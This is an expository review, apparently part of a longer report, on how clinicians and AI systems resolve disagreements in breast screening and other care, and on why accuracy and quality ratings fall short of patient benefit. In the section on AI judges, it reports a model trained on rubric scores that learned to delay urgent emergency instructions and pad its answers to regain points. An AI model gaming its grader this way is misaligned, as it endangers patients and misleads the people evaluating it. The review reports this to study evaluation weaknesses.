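A discrepancy rule that works well at first can start to flag too many cases without anyone changing it. Kelly and colleagues saw this when they ran their AI silently on 9,266 new screens at two London services. They had set the AI's operating points using images from around 2016, but the new screens were from 2023 and 2024. After two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first human reader recalled 5.3%.

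A gap of this size guarantees extra reviews. If the AI flags 12.3% of women and the reader 5.3%, they must disagree about at least 7% of all women, even if the AI flags everyone the reader does. The team had set two limits: the AI's recall rate could be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate had to stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. They raised the operating point, which lowered the AI's recall rate to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. The first reader's rate was 4.7% at both, so the AI was now exactly at the 2-point limit at the first service but still more than 5 points above the reader at the second.

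The AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as accurately in the new images as in the old ones, but its scores had shifted upwards relative to the operating point. New equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the AI's recall rate was 10.9% for images from a newer mammography machine and 6.3% for its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective over the years, and the mix of patients had changed.

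The team used recall rates for the reset because cancer outcomes were not yet available. This is practical, but a high recall rate does not prove the operating point is wrong, because the AI might be flagging real cancers that readers miss. Raising the operating point would then miss those cancers too. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, so two weeks of data may not be enough to separate drift from chance. A service should check any reset against cancer outcomes once it has them.

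GEMINI had a milder version of the problem. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the vendor had recommended recalibration before the start, but time and governance constraints ruled it out. The site paused changes to its mammography machines during the study. A hospital that uses the AI for years can't pause such changes for that long, so it needs a named person who can change the operating point and a written limit that triggers the change.

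### Auditing the agreed cases

Recall and discrepancy rates can't reveal errors that the clinician and the AI both make. In the invented example, both are wrong in 3% of all cases, so 4.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If both were wrong in 8% of all cases, 9.9% of the agreed answers would be wrong. A check of 300 randomly chosen agreed cases would find about 13 errors at the lower rate and 30 at the higher, which is enough to distinguish the two.

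Shared errors may be common among difficult cases. In the Sossavi study, second readers could see the first reader's marks. They agreed with the first reader's verdict in 1,479 of 1,760 double readings, and in 233 of those both were wrong. Comparing the two verdicts could not have flagged any of the 233. These figures combine AI and human first readers, and the team deliberately included many cancers, so the rate would be different in ordinary screening.

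If the auditor is another clinician looking at the same image, she may miss what the first one missed, and the audit will then underestimate the errors. A later scan, a biopsy or the patient's progress over some months provides better evidence. The auditor also shouldn't know that the clinician and the AI agreed, since that would encourage her to agree as well.

Breast screening needs a different kind of audit because cancer is rare, so most agreed answers are correct. About 3 in every 1,000 women in the Kelly study had an interval cancer, so a random check of 300 agreed cases might well contain none. Screening programmes instead follow all the women and count the cancers that appear before the next screen. Most clinics have no register for this kind of follow-up, but their errors are usually more frequent, so a modest random sample is more useful there than in screening.

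## Joint review: who settles a discrepancy, what they see and how often they are right

In joint review, someone has to settle each discrepancy. In the invented example, patients do better under joint review than with the AI alone only if the reviewers are right in more than 58.6% of discrepancies.

### Who reviews the case

The clinician who gave the first answer can review her own discrepancies. She already knows the case, so the review is quick, and she stays responsible for the case throughout. But she may be inclined to defend her first answer. If she always kept it, she would be right in 12 of every 29 discrepancies (41%). If she always switched to the AI's answer, she would be right in 17 (59%), which is no better than using the AI alone. The arrangement is close to AI-second advice-taking, except that the AI doesn't see her answer and so can't copy it.

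A second clinician has no answer of her own to defend, but each discrepancy then takes up a colleague's time. Kelly and colleagues, using figures from an earlier British study, estimate that an arbitration read takes 132 seconds and an ordinary screening read takes 25. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose the second radiologist in the chest X-ray example had agreed with the first that the man needed no CT scan, and he turned out to have lung cancer. Two people would have dismissed a warning that is still in the hospital's records, so the hospital should decide beforehand which of them is responsible.

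Breast screening services often use a pair or a panel of reviewers, as GEMINI did with its senior readers. Two people may notice different things, but they take twice the staff time, and a junior member may defer to a senior one. How they settle disagreements also affects which women are recalled. Suppose each reviewer alone would recall 60% of the women with cancer who reach review and 20% of those without it, and that their judgements are independent. If the pair recalls a woman only when both want to, it recalls 36% of those with cancer and 4% of the others. If one vote is enough, it recalls 84% and 36%. Pairs who talk until they agree will probably have recall rates between these.

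### What reviewers can see

Four studies set up joint review in different ways. In London, Warren and colleagues had pairs of readers arbitrate past screens. In Stockholm, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues ran ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in a working screening service (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023). In Strasbourg, Sossavi and colleagues had second readers check answers from an AI or a human colleague. The Seoul study, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, reconstructed joint review from answers that eye specialists had already recorded.

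| Study | Who decides | Which cases | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | A pair of readers | Disagreements at one centre, every proposed recall at the other | Current and earlier mammograms, then the AI's boxes and the first reader's notes |
| Stockholm | Two radiologists | Every case that a radiologist or the AI flags | Mammograms, medical history, the AI's scores and outlines |
| Strasbourg | One second reader | Every case | Current mammograms with the first reader's boxes, and in half the cases whether that reader was the AI |
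| Seoul | A third specialist, whose answer was already on file | Disagreements | The photograph alone |

Extra information can help the reviewer but may make her judgment less independent. A box around a suspicious area saves her from searching the whole image, but she may then look less carefully at the rest of it. If she knows how the earlier readers voted, she may count votes instead of judging the image. Earlier mammograms, which the AI in the London study did not have, are different because they give her new evidence.

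Most of these reviewers had little idea why the AI had flagged a case. The London readers saw boxes without scores, so a barely suspicious area looked the same as an obvious one. The boxes also didn't explain what was worrying about an area, as a colleague's note can. The missing explanation is a practical obstacle too, because Kelly and colleagues found that the computer system for English breast screening required a reason for each recall and the AI gave none.

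Reviewers can keep some independence by looking at the images before they see other findings. The London pairs had to go through the current and earlier mammograms before the AI's boxes and the first reader's notes appeared. But they did not have to record a verdict at that point, so the study can't show how often the boxes changed their minds.

### The London arbitration study

Warren and colleagues analysed 45,602 of 50,000 women, leaving out 4,354 whose mammograms were unsuitable for the AI and 44 with inadequate records. Over 39 months of follow-up, 723 of the women analysed were diagnosed with cancer: 352 from the original screen, 136 as interval cancers and 235 at the next screen three years later.

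The study compared two arms for the same women. The human arm used the decisions of the two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's mammography AI. Together, the arms produced 8,732 arbitrations, which 22 accredited readers handled in changing pairs. The readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. Their training included a 10-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer.

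In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either of the two readers in that arm, human or AI, marked her for recall.

| Women recalled | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
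| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The first row favours the human arm because it counts cancers that, by definition, the original readers helped to find. The next two rows are a better guide to whether AI could lead to earlier diagnoses. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged about twice as many interval cancers as the human arm and more than twice as many next-screen cancers, but arbitration overturned most of these flags.

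Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the 723 cancers and the human arm 403, a lead of 70. After arbitration, the lead was 9 (356 against 347). That is a difference in sensitivity of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), which could be due to chance. The study met its formal goal of showing that the AI arm was no more than 5 points worse in either sensitivity or specificity. Both sensitivities after arbitration are close to 50% because the count includes cancers that appeared up to three years later, some of which nobody could have seen at the time.

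Arbitration did cut false alarms, which is its usual purpose. The AI arm had more of them than the human arm before arbitration and slightly fewer afterwards. The reduction came from the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, where the recall rate was 3.7% of women in the AI arm and 4.3% in the human arm. One likely reason is that the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than the second human reader did, so more proposed recalls went to arbitration. The rate barely differed between arms at the other centre, which already arbitrated every proposed recall.

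Screening reads fell by 50% in the AI arm, and arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues report a 40% saving in reading time if an arbitration takes as long as five reads, but applying that assumption to their counts gives about 34%, close to the saving Kelly and colleagues estimated.

### The 93 overruled cancers

In 93 women with cancer, the AI recommended a recall and the reviewers overruled it. Of these cancers, 13 were ones that the original screen had found, 28 were interval cancers and 52 came to light at the next screen. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the women, which allowed the team to check where the AI had put its boxes:

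- in 36 women, it had marked the wrong place;
- in 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else;
- in 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other area;
- in 4, who had more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.

For the 36 women, the AI's recall was correct only in that each woman had a cancer somewhere outside the AI's box. A reviewer who saw healthy tissue inside the box had good grounds to dismiss the recall. If she had recalled the woman anyway, the follow-up tests might have concentrated on the wrong area. The other 48 women are more likely to have missed an earlier diagnosis because a reviewer dismissed the recall, although it is unclear how many of their cancers further tests would have confirmed at that stage.

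Earlier mammograms probably explain some of the dismissals. About three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Reviewers often said the earlier images, which the AI had not seen, had changed their decision. In a survey at the end, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable for women with earlier images, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, usually harmless).

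False boxes may also have made reviewers doubt correct ones. Women with cancer whose AI result was overruled averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A reviewer who has just rejected a box in one breast may be less likely to trust a box in the other.

For cancers that the original screen had missed, reviewers in the study overruled the AI's correct flags about as often as its false alarms. The AI had flagged about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers appeared later, and reviewers overruled 80 of those flags (76%). It had also flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and reviewers overruled 2,307 of those flags (74%). Reviewers did far better with cancers that the original screen had found, overruling only 13 of roughly 330 correct flags.

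This is less damning than it sounds, because the AI marked the wrong place in around half of the later cancers it flagged, and a reviewer can't be expected to tell those flags from false ones. But the reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor guide to their value. Only 584 of the 8,732 arbitrations involved a woman with cancer, so a pair that dismissed every case would have been right 93% of the time. In clinics where the disease is common, dismissing flags by default is much less safe, and reviewers may behave differently.

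### A simulation without reviewers

Kelly and colleagues used the same version of the AI, and their five services included the two London centres. They estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would increase cancer detection by 17.7% (from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women) where services arbitrate every proposed recall, and by 20.2% where they arbitrate only disagreements.

These figures count cancers that the first reader or the AI flagged. The study was retrospective, and nobody had arbitrated the AI's flags, so the team could model how many cases would go to arbitration but not what the reviewers would decide. In effect, the team assumed that reviewers would never dismiss one of these cancers.

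The two studies' results agree closely when they measure the same thing. In the London arbitration study, the AI arm flagged 17.4% more cancers than the human arm before arbitration (473 against 403). After arbitration, it recalled only 2.6% more cancers (356 against 347). A service that planned for 17.7% more cancers, based on the simulation, would therefore probably detect fewer than it expected.

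Future simulations could include arbitration by using the London reviewers' rates of overruling. Those rates would be a rough guide at best, because the reviewers were new to the AI, saw no scores and knew their decisions would not affect any patient.

### Joint review in live screening

In ScreenTrustCAD, reviewers in Stockholm decided which women came back for tests. The study included 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system from the Korean company Lunit each assessed every mammogram without seeing the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists met for a consensus discussion. The pair could include someone who had already read the case, so the review was not always independent of the first readings.

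Because every woman had all three reads, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| First-stage readers | Sent to consensus discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

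With one radiologist and the AI, the hospital would have held 21% more discussions than with two radiologists, recalled 4% fewer women and found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The row for the AI alone also depends on radiologists' judgement, because two of them discussed each case that the AI flagged. The 4% increase in cancers found cannot be compared directly with the London result, because ScreenTrustCAD counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the screen.

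Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later analysed how the discussion treated flags from different readers for 54,991 of the women.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
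| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Reviewers recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, but the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Reviewers recalled more than half the women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, and 97.5% of those recalls were false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flag had invasive cancer, compared with about 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag.

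The reviewers may have picked out the 86 most convincing of the AI's flags and left 1,800 that contained few cancers. The AI had marked the right place in all 19 cancers that only it had flagged, which is consistent with reviewers accepting well-placed marks and rejecting the rest. Whether they should have recalled many more of the AI's cases depends on how many cancers appeared later among the women they did not recall.

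Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for those cancers, but no results appear to be out yet. The follow-up could show how many cancers the reviewers dismissed. It could not compare interval cancer rates between one radiologist with AI and two radiologists, because every woman had all three reads. That comparison needs a randomised trial such as MASAI, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

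The AI may also be able to contribute more than the trial showed. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the reviewers knew that two colleagues had found nothing, and Dembrower and colleagues believe this made them less likely to recall the woman. In a service with one radiologist and the AI, only one colleague would have found nothing, so the effect might be weaker.

The hospital has worked that way since June 2023. Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, reports from a conference talk by Karin Dembrower that the recall rate has fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12.2%. Imaging Technology News (2024) quotes her as saying that the five-to-six-week wait for a clinical mammogram has disappeared.

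These figures are encouraging, but they compare different periods without a control group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Nicholls also gives a 13% fall in false positives, which doesn't fit the other figures. If recalls fell by 26% while detected cancers rose, false recalls must have fallen by more than 26%, so the 13% probably refers to an earlier stage. Dembrower told the conference that the radiologist remains the decision-maker. Radiologists are therefore responsible for the decision, and the results depend on how they treat the AI's flags.

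### Does it matter who made the mistake?

A reviewer might treat the same mistake differently depending on whether it came from a machine or a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues tested this with mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Four radiologists checked every case as second readers. The researchers randomly assigned each case to show either the AI's boxes or a human first reader's, and to reveal or conceal the source. The boxes looked the same whichever source they came from.

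Unlike in joint review, the second reader saw every case, including those without a discrepancy, and had one earlier answer instead of two. Her task was still similar, because she had to accept or overrule someone else's reading.

Across 1,760 readings, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 of 316 correct flags and raised 55 false alarms where the first reader had correctly flagged nothing. Overall, they fixed 213 errors and introduced 68.

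Second readers were more willing to overturn the AI's answer than a human's. For first answers that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had given the first answer (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). If second readers corrected 40% of human errors, for example, this odds ratio would correspond to correcting about 58% of the AI's, which is less than double. Most of the effect came from removing the AI's false alarms.

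Telling second readers that the first reading came from the AI led them to correct it more often, in 19.1% of readings rather than 13.6%. These appear to be shares of all the readings in which the AI went first (84 and 60 of 440), so the share of its errors that they corrected would be higher.

However, second readers were sceptical of some correct flags too. They dismissed 13, all from the AI. Most of the cancers they dismissed were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Disclosure made little difference, since readers dismissed seven of the flags when they knew the source and six when they didn't. They may have found these marks unconvincing regardless of their source.

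Extra scrutiny also did not make up for the AI's larger number of false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The second readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, which might have helped them dismiss more false alarms. One of the study's authors works for the AI's manufacturer.

The high share of cancers may have changed the readers' behaviour too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of the mammograms in a test set where half the women had cancer. The original radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms in routine screening. The comparison between AI and human first readers in Strasbourg should be more reliable than their individual rates, because both rates came from the same set of women.

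### Strict and lenient reviewers

In the Seoul fundus study, reviewers could not react to the AI, because the three retina specialists had labelled the 6,904 photographs without seeing its output. To simulate a review, the researchers looked up the label that a specialist who had not taken part in the first stage had already given, so the final answer was always the majority vote of the AI and two specialists. Any difference between reviewers therefore came from their own standards.

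Those standards varied widely for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. One specialist called 17.4% of the photographs positive, another 12.5% and the third 7.8%. When the AI voted with the two specialists who called the fewest photographs positive, the vote detected 84.2% of cases, about the same as the 84.5% for three specialists without AI. When the group included the specialist who called the most positive, the vote detected 91.6% or 95.0% of cases, depending on the other specialist, but raised more false alarms.

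The reason is that a case which only the AI detects needs one more vote. Two strict specialists will often outvote the AI, just as the London pairs overruled it on most of the later cancers it had flagged. Specialists are better at rejecting the AI's false alarms. The vote removed between 64% and 94% of its 358 false alarms for macular degeneration, depending on the specialists.

Misses are harder to correct by vote, because both specialists have to spot the disease to outvote the AI. The vote corrected between 2 and 20 of the 67 cases of macular degeneration that the AI had missed. For the study's other two diseases, diabetic retinopathy and retinal vein occlusion, the specialists agreed much more closely, and the choice of reviewer made little difference to the final accuracy.

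The AI arrangement needed 1.02 to 1.11 human reads per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 without AI. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the software. A hospital could match the AI's operating point to its readers, and could also measure how often each reviewer overrules the AI and how often the reviewer is right to do so.

### Ways to improve review

Hiding the source of an answer could in principle reduce bias against the AI, but it showed no benefit when the Strasbourg experiment tested it directly. Readers corrected fewer errors when they did not know the source, and they dismissed about as many correct flags. Hiding the source would also be hard in practice, because the AI's boxes look nothing like a colleague's handwritten diagram. Warren and colleagues considered it impossible in their study for a similar reason.

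More practice with the software may not stop readers from dismissing correct marks. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, a study of older software for chest X-rays, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks, 16 in the first two sets of images and 16 in the last two. Most of these nodules were hard to see, which may explain the dismissals better than unfamiliarity with the software does. Warren and colleagues suggest that feedback on the AI's predictions and the cancer outcomes may help readers interpret its flags.

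Warren and colleagues also suggest that the software give a confidence value for each box, name the type of abnormality, compare the image with earlier ones and mark fewer harmless areas. They tested none of these changes. The Stockholm reviewers already had a score for each finding and recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, but there was no comparison group without scores, so the effect of the scores is unknown. Marking fewer areas has some indirect support. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which more prompts were associated with longer reading times, and the study's researchers caution against changes that add prompts.

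A hospital could also ask reviewers to give a reason whenever they overrule the AI. None of the four studies tried this, but it would take little effort and would distinguish reasons such as "the box is on healthy tissue" and "this has not changed since the last screen". The Seoul researchers propose a related check for reviewers who can revise their answer after seeing the AI's. The software would store both answers, so the hospital could count how often the AI's output improved a decision and how often it made one worse.

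Following up the flags that reviewers overrule may be the most valuable addition. In the London study, reviewers overruled the AI's recall of 2,400 women, 93 of whom (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The rate among all women not recalled in the AI arm was about 0.8%. Women whose flags were overruled had nearly five times that risk, even though reviewers had good reasons to reject many of the individual marks.

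Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or extra imaging for selected women as possible uses of AI, but did not test either. If a service offered one of these to all 2,400 women, it would examine about 26 for each one with cancer, compared with about 5 for an ordinary recall in the AI arm. Some of those cancers would also be too small to find at an earlier follow-up. A trial is needed to show whether the benefit would justify the cost and worry.

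Discrepancies may be easier to resolve in other kinds of clinical work than in screening. A screening reviewer usually has to choose between calling a healthy-looking woman back and leaving her until the next round, which in England is three years away. The radiologist who doubts the AI about the shadow on the man's lung can order a repeat X-ray in a few weeks, and a physician who disagrees with it about a blood clot can often get another test the same day.

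## What clinical utility is, and why ratings of quality do not measure it

The London and Stockholm studies counted recalls and the cancers found through them. Women go for screening because they hope to live longer or need less treatment, and a recall is only one step towards that. *Downstream clinical utility* is the effect that using a mode has on patients' treatment and health, net of harms and costs. Most research on clinicians and AI measures something earlier and easier to count, such as accuracy or the quality of a note, and a mode can score well on those without helping patients.

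### Six levels between an image and a patient's health

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) divides the assessment of a scan into six levels. Success at one level is necessary for success at the next but doesn't guarantee it. The table applies the levels to an invented hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and replaces its AI with a version better at detecting faint shadows.

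| Level | What researchers measure | What happens to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the output is clear and reliable | The new version marks 50 faint shadows that the old one missed |
| 2. Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity | 10 of the 50 are cancers and 40 are scars |
| 3. The clinician's thinking | Whether her diagnosis changes | The radiologist takes 4 of the cancers for scars and suspects cancer in 6 |
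| 4. Treatment | Whether the plan for the patient changes | 2 of the 6 patients were already booked for a CT scan, so the plan changes for 4 |
| 5. Health | Whether patients live longer or better | 2 of the 4 cancers have already spread, so earlier treatment helps 2 patients |
| 6. Society | Costs and benefits for everyone | The extra scans cost money and make other patients wait longer for theirs |

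The vendor could truthfully advertise 10 more cancers found, though only two patients were better off.

Modes usually start to differ at level 3. The AI's own accuracy is the same whether the radiologist sees its answer before or after forming her own, unless the AI is given her answer first, as it was in the Everett trial. Testing the AI alone therefore can't show which mode to use. *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a statement by six radiology societies, says that value to patients starts one level higher, at treatment, and that much of the research on diagnostic radiology goes no further than accuracy. For example, it says that an excellent MRI scan of a healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of ordinary back pain may do less good than an average CT scan of a painter who has fallen off a ladder and hit his head.

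Researchers stop early because health outcomes are slow to appear and often rare. They use a *surrogate outcome*, a measure that stands in for the one patients care about. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* explains that radiologists generally accept accuracy as a surrogate because they assume, often wrongly, that treatment will help.

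A surrogate is more trustworthy when other studies have linked it to health outcomes. The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy is a good surrogate because of its link to later bowel cancer. The 10-point scale for discharge summaries in the Kyoto trial has no such support, and nobody knows whether an extra point would prevent any readmissions.

A product can reach the market without evidence from the higher levels. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, explains that studies for the US Food and Drug Administration mostly cover technical quality and accuracy, and that this may not be enough for insurers deciding whether to pay for a test.

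### A gain that stopped short of patients' health

One example is AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. Its users are clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. As they type their notes, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background and shows a green light for no problem, yellow for a minor problem or red for a critical one. This is advice-taking in which the clinician usually answers before seeing the AI's advice.

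*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported the first large study of AI Consult, covering nearly 40,000 visits. According to Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly.

A randomised trial followed, with 9,691 patients. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that a panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool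 (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial therefore found that decisions were rated better with the tool, but it found no clear effect on health. One likely reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if their treatment is slightly wrong. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The tool may have a small benefit that this trial could not detect. The 23% figure is weak evidence of a benefit, because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

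A two-week outcome can also miss benefits that come later. One clinical officer told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the prompt, the boy might well have been no worse after 14 days but much worse a few years later.

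Harmful advice can get through the same steps. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an AI system deployed in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical record. Clinicians' acceptance of advice is a level 3 or 4 result, and a hospital can't tell from it whether the advice was harmful.

### What ratings capture and what they miss

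*Perceived quality* is how good users, patients or graders judge an output to be, regardless of what happens to the patient.

Satisfaction shows whether clinicians are likely to keep using a tool, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Nearly all the physicians in the Everett trial enjoyed using a system that often copied their own answers. In the London arbitration study, Warren and colleagues asked readers how satisfied they were with the AI's assessment of each case. Readers were dissatisfied with the assessment in 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm, but in 87% of the 93 cases where the AI flagged a woman, the readers overruled it, and she turned out to have cancer. Some of that dissatisfaction was fair, because the AI had often marked the wrong place. But tuning the software to these ratings would have made it less likely to flag those women.

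Another method is to show graders two texts and ask which they prefer. The answer depends on who grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which replacing an expert panel with an AI grader changed the preferred text in 41.7% of pairs. A preference also does not show whether the preferred text is good enough, since both texts may leave out the same drug allergy.

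Rubrics are more specific. In Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, blinded physicians scored answers to 507 written cases from 1 to 5 in 11 domains, including accuracy, safety and communication. Separate scores show where an answer is weak, but averaging them can hide the weakness. An answer that scores 5 in ten domains and 1 for safety averages 4.6. Because the cases were written, even a perfect safety score would only be a judgment about what might happen to a patient.

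Graders also score only what the rubric lists. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no item for follow-up instructions, the note can pass.

A high score for agreement with experts means little if the experts disagree with each other. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgments the researchers treated as correct.

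High agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. In an example from the same paper, clinicians consider 5 of 100 notes unsafe. One AI grader passes all 100, and another rejects the five unsafe notes along with five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but only the second would protect any patients.

### Scores from another AI

Clinicians can't read every draft that language models produce, so developers increasingly use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues tested eight judge designs and report that they detected added or altered facts well, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. This weakness is serious because omissions were the most common fault in the UC Davis drafts. It also casts doubt on the high marks for thoroughness that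 a language model gave the notes in the Wisconsin scribe trial.

Another evaluation tested a tool that supports decisions about children's care. Judges given a simple pass-or-fail instruction passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The wording of the instruction can affect a judge's verdict more than the notes being judged. In an audit of three commercial scribes, the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors with one instruction and 79.0% with another, though nothing else changed.

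These weaknesses get worse when a developer uses the scores to improve the product. If a judge overlooks omissions and the developer keeps whichever version scores highest, the chosen version may omit more. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model trained on the sum of its rubric points. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling the emergency services, and to recover the lost points with extra advice. Its score rose, but its answers became less appropriate than before training when assessed against physicians' criteria that the training had not used. The study didn't measure harm to patients.

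### Unsafe decisions behind correct diagnoses

Chen and colleagues tested whether a correct final diagnosis means that the decisions before it were safe. They used 96 heart patients' admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV (a database of US hospital records) and 108 written cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests and treatment and decide whether the patient should go home.

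An AI judge rated the potential harm of every decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Clinicians rated a sample of 300 complete replays. Three clinicians scored each decision, and a senior physician settled wide disagreements. The AI judge and the clinicians had the final diagnosis but were told to rate each decision on the evidence available at the time.

Among the hospital cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%) included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. The most common failure in the hospital cases was leaving out an urgent action. For example, a system could correctly diagnose a heart attack by the end of the stay but fail to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day.

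More accurate systems were not always safer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of hospital cases, but made a potentially harmful decision in 35.2% of the cases it diagnosed acceptably. A hospital that chose between Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on diagnostic accuracy would pick Gemma-3-27B, which made potentially harmful decisions in a larger share of such cases.

The audit rated what could have happened if someone had followed the advice, so its percentages are not rates of injury. The systems also worked without a clinician, who might have stopped many of the errors. Doctors working without AI probably take some risky steps on the way to a correct diagnosis too. The audit has no rate for those doctors on the same scale, so it can't show that AI is more dangerous than ordinary care.

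The AI judge agreed moderately well with the clinicians on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54), but much less on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (kappa 0.21). It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. This judge was too strict, whereas the judges that accepted unsafe advice about children were too lenient, so a hospital can't correct for an AI judge's errors by assuming that they always go in the same direction.

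The clinicians also disagreed with each other. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors for moderate or severe harm, their agreement was 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge may therefore differ from the clinicians partly because harm is hard to rate. Chen and colleagues treat any safety rate as a claim about a stated standard, so a study has to report who set the standard and how they resolved disagreements.

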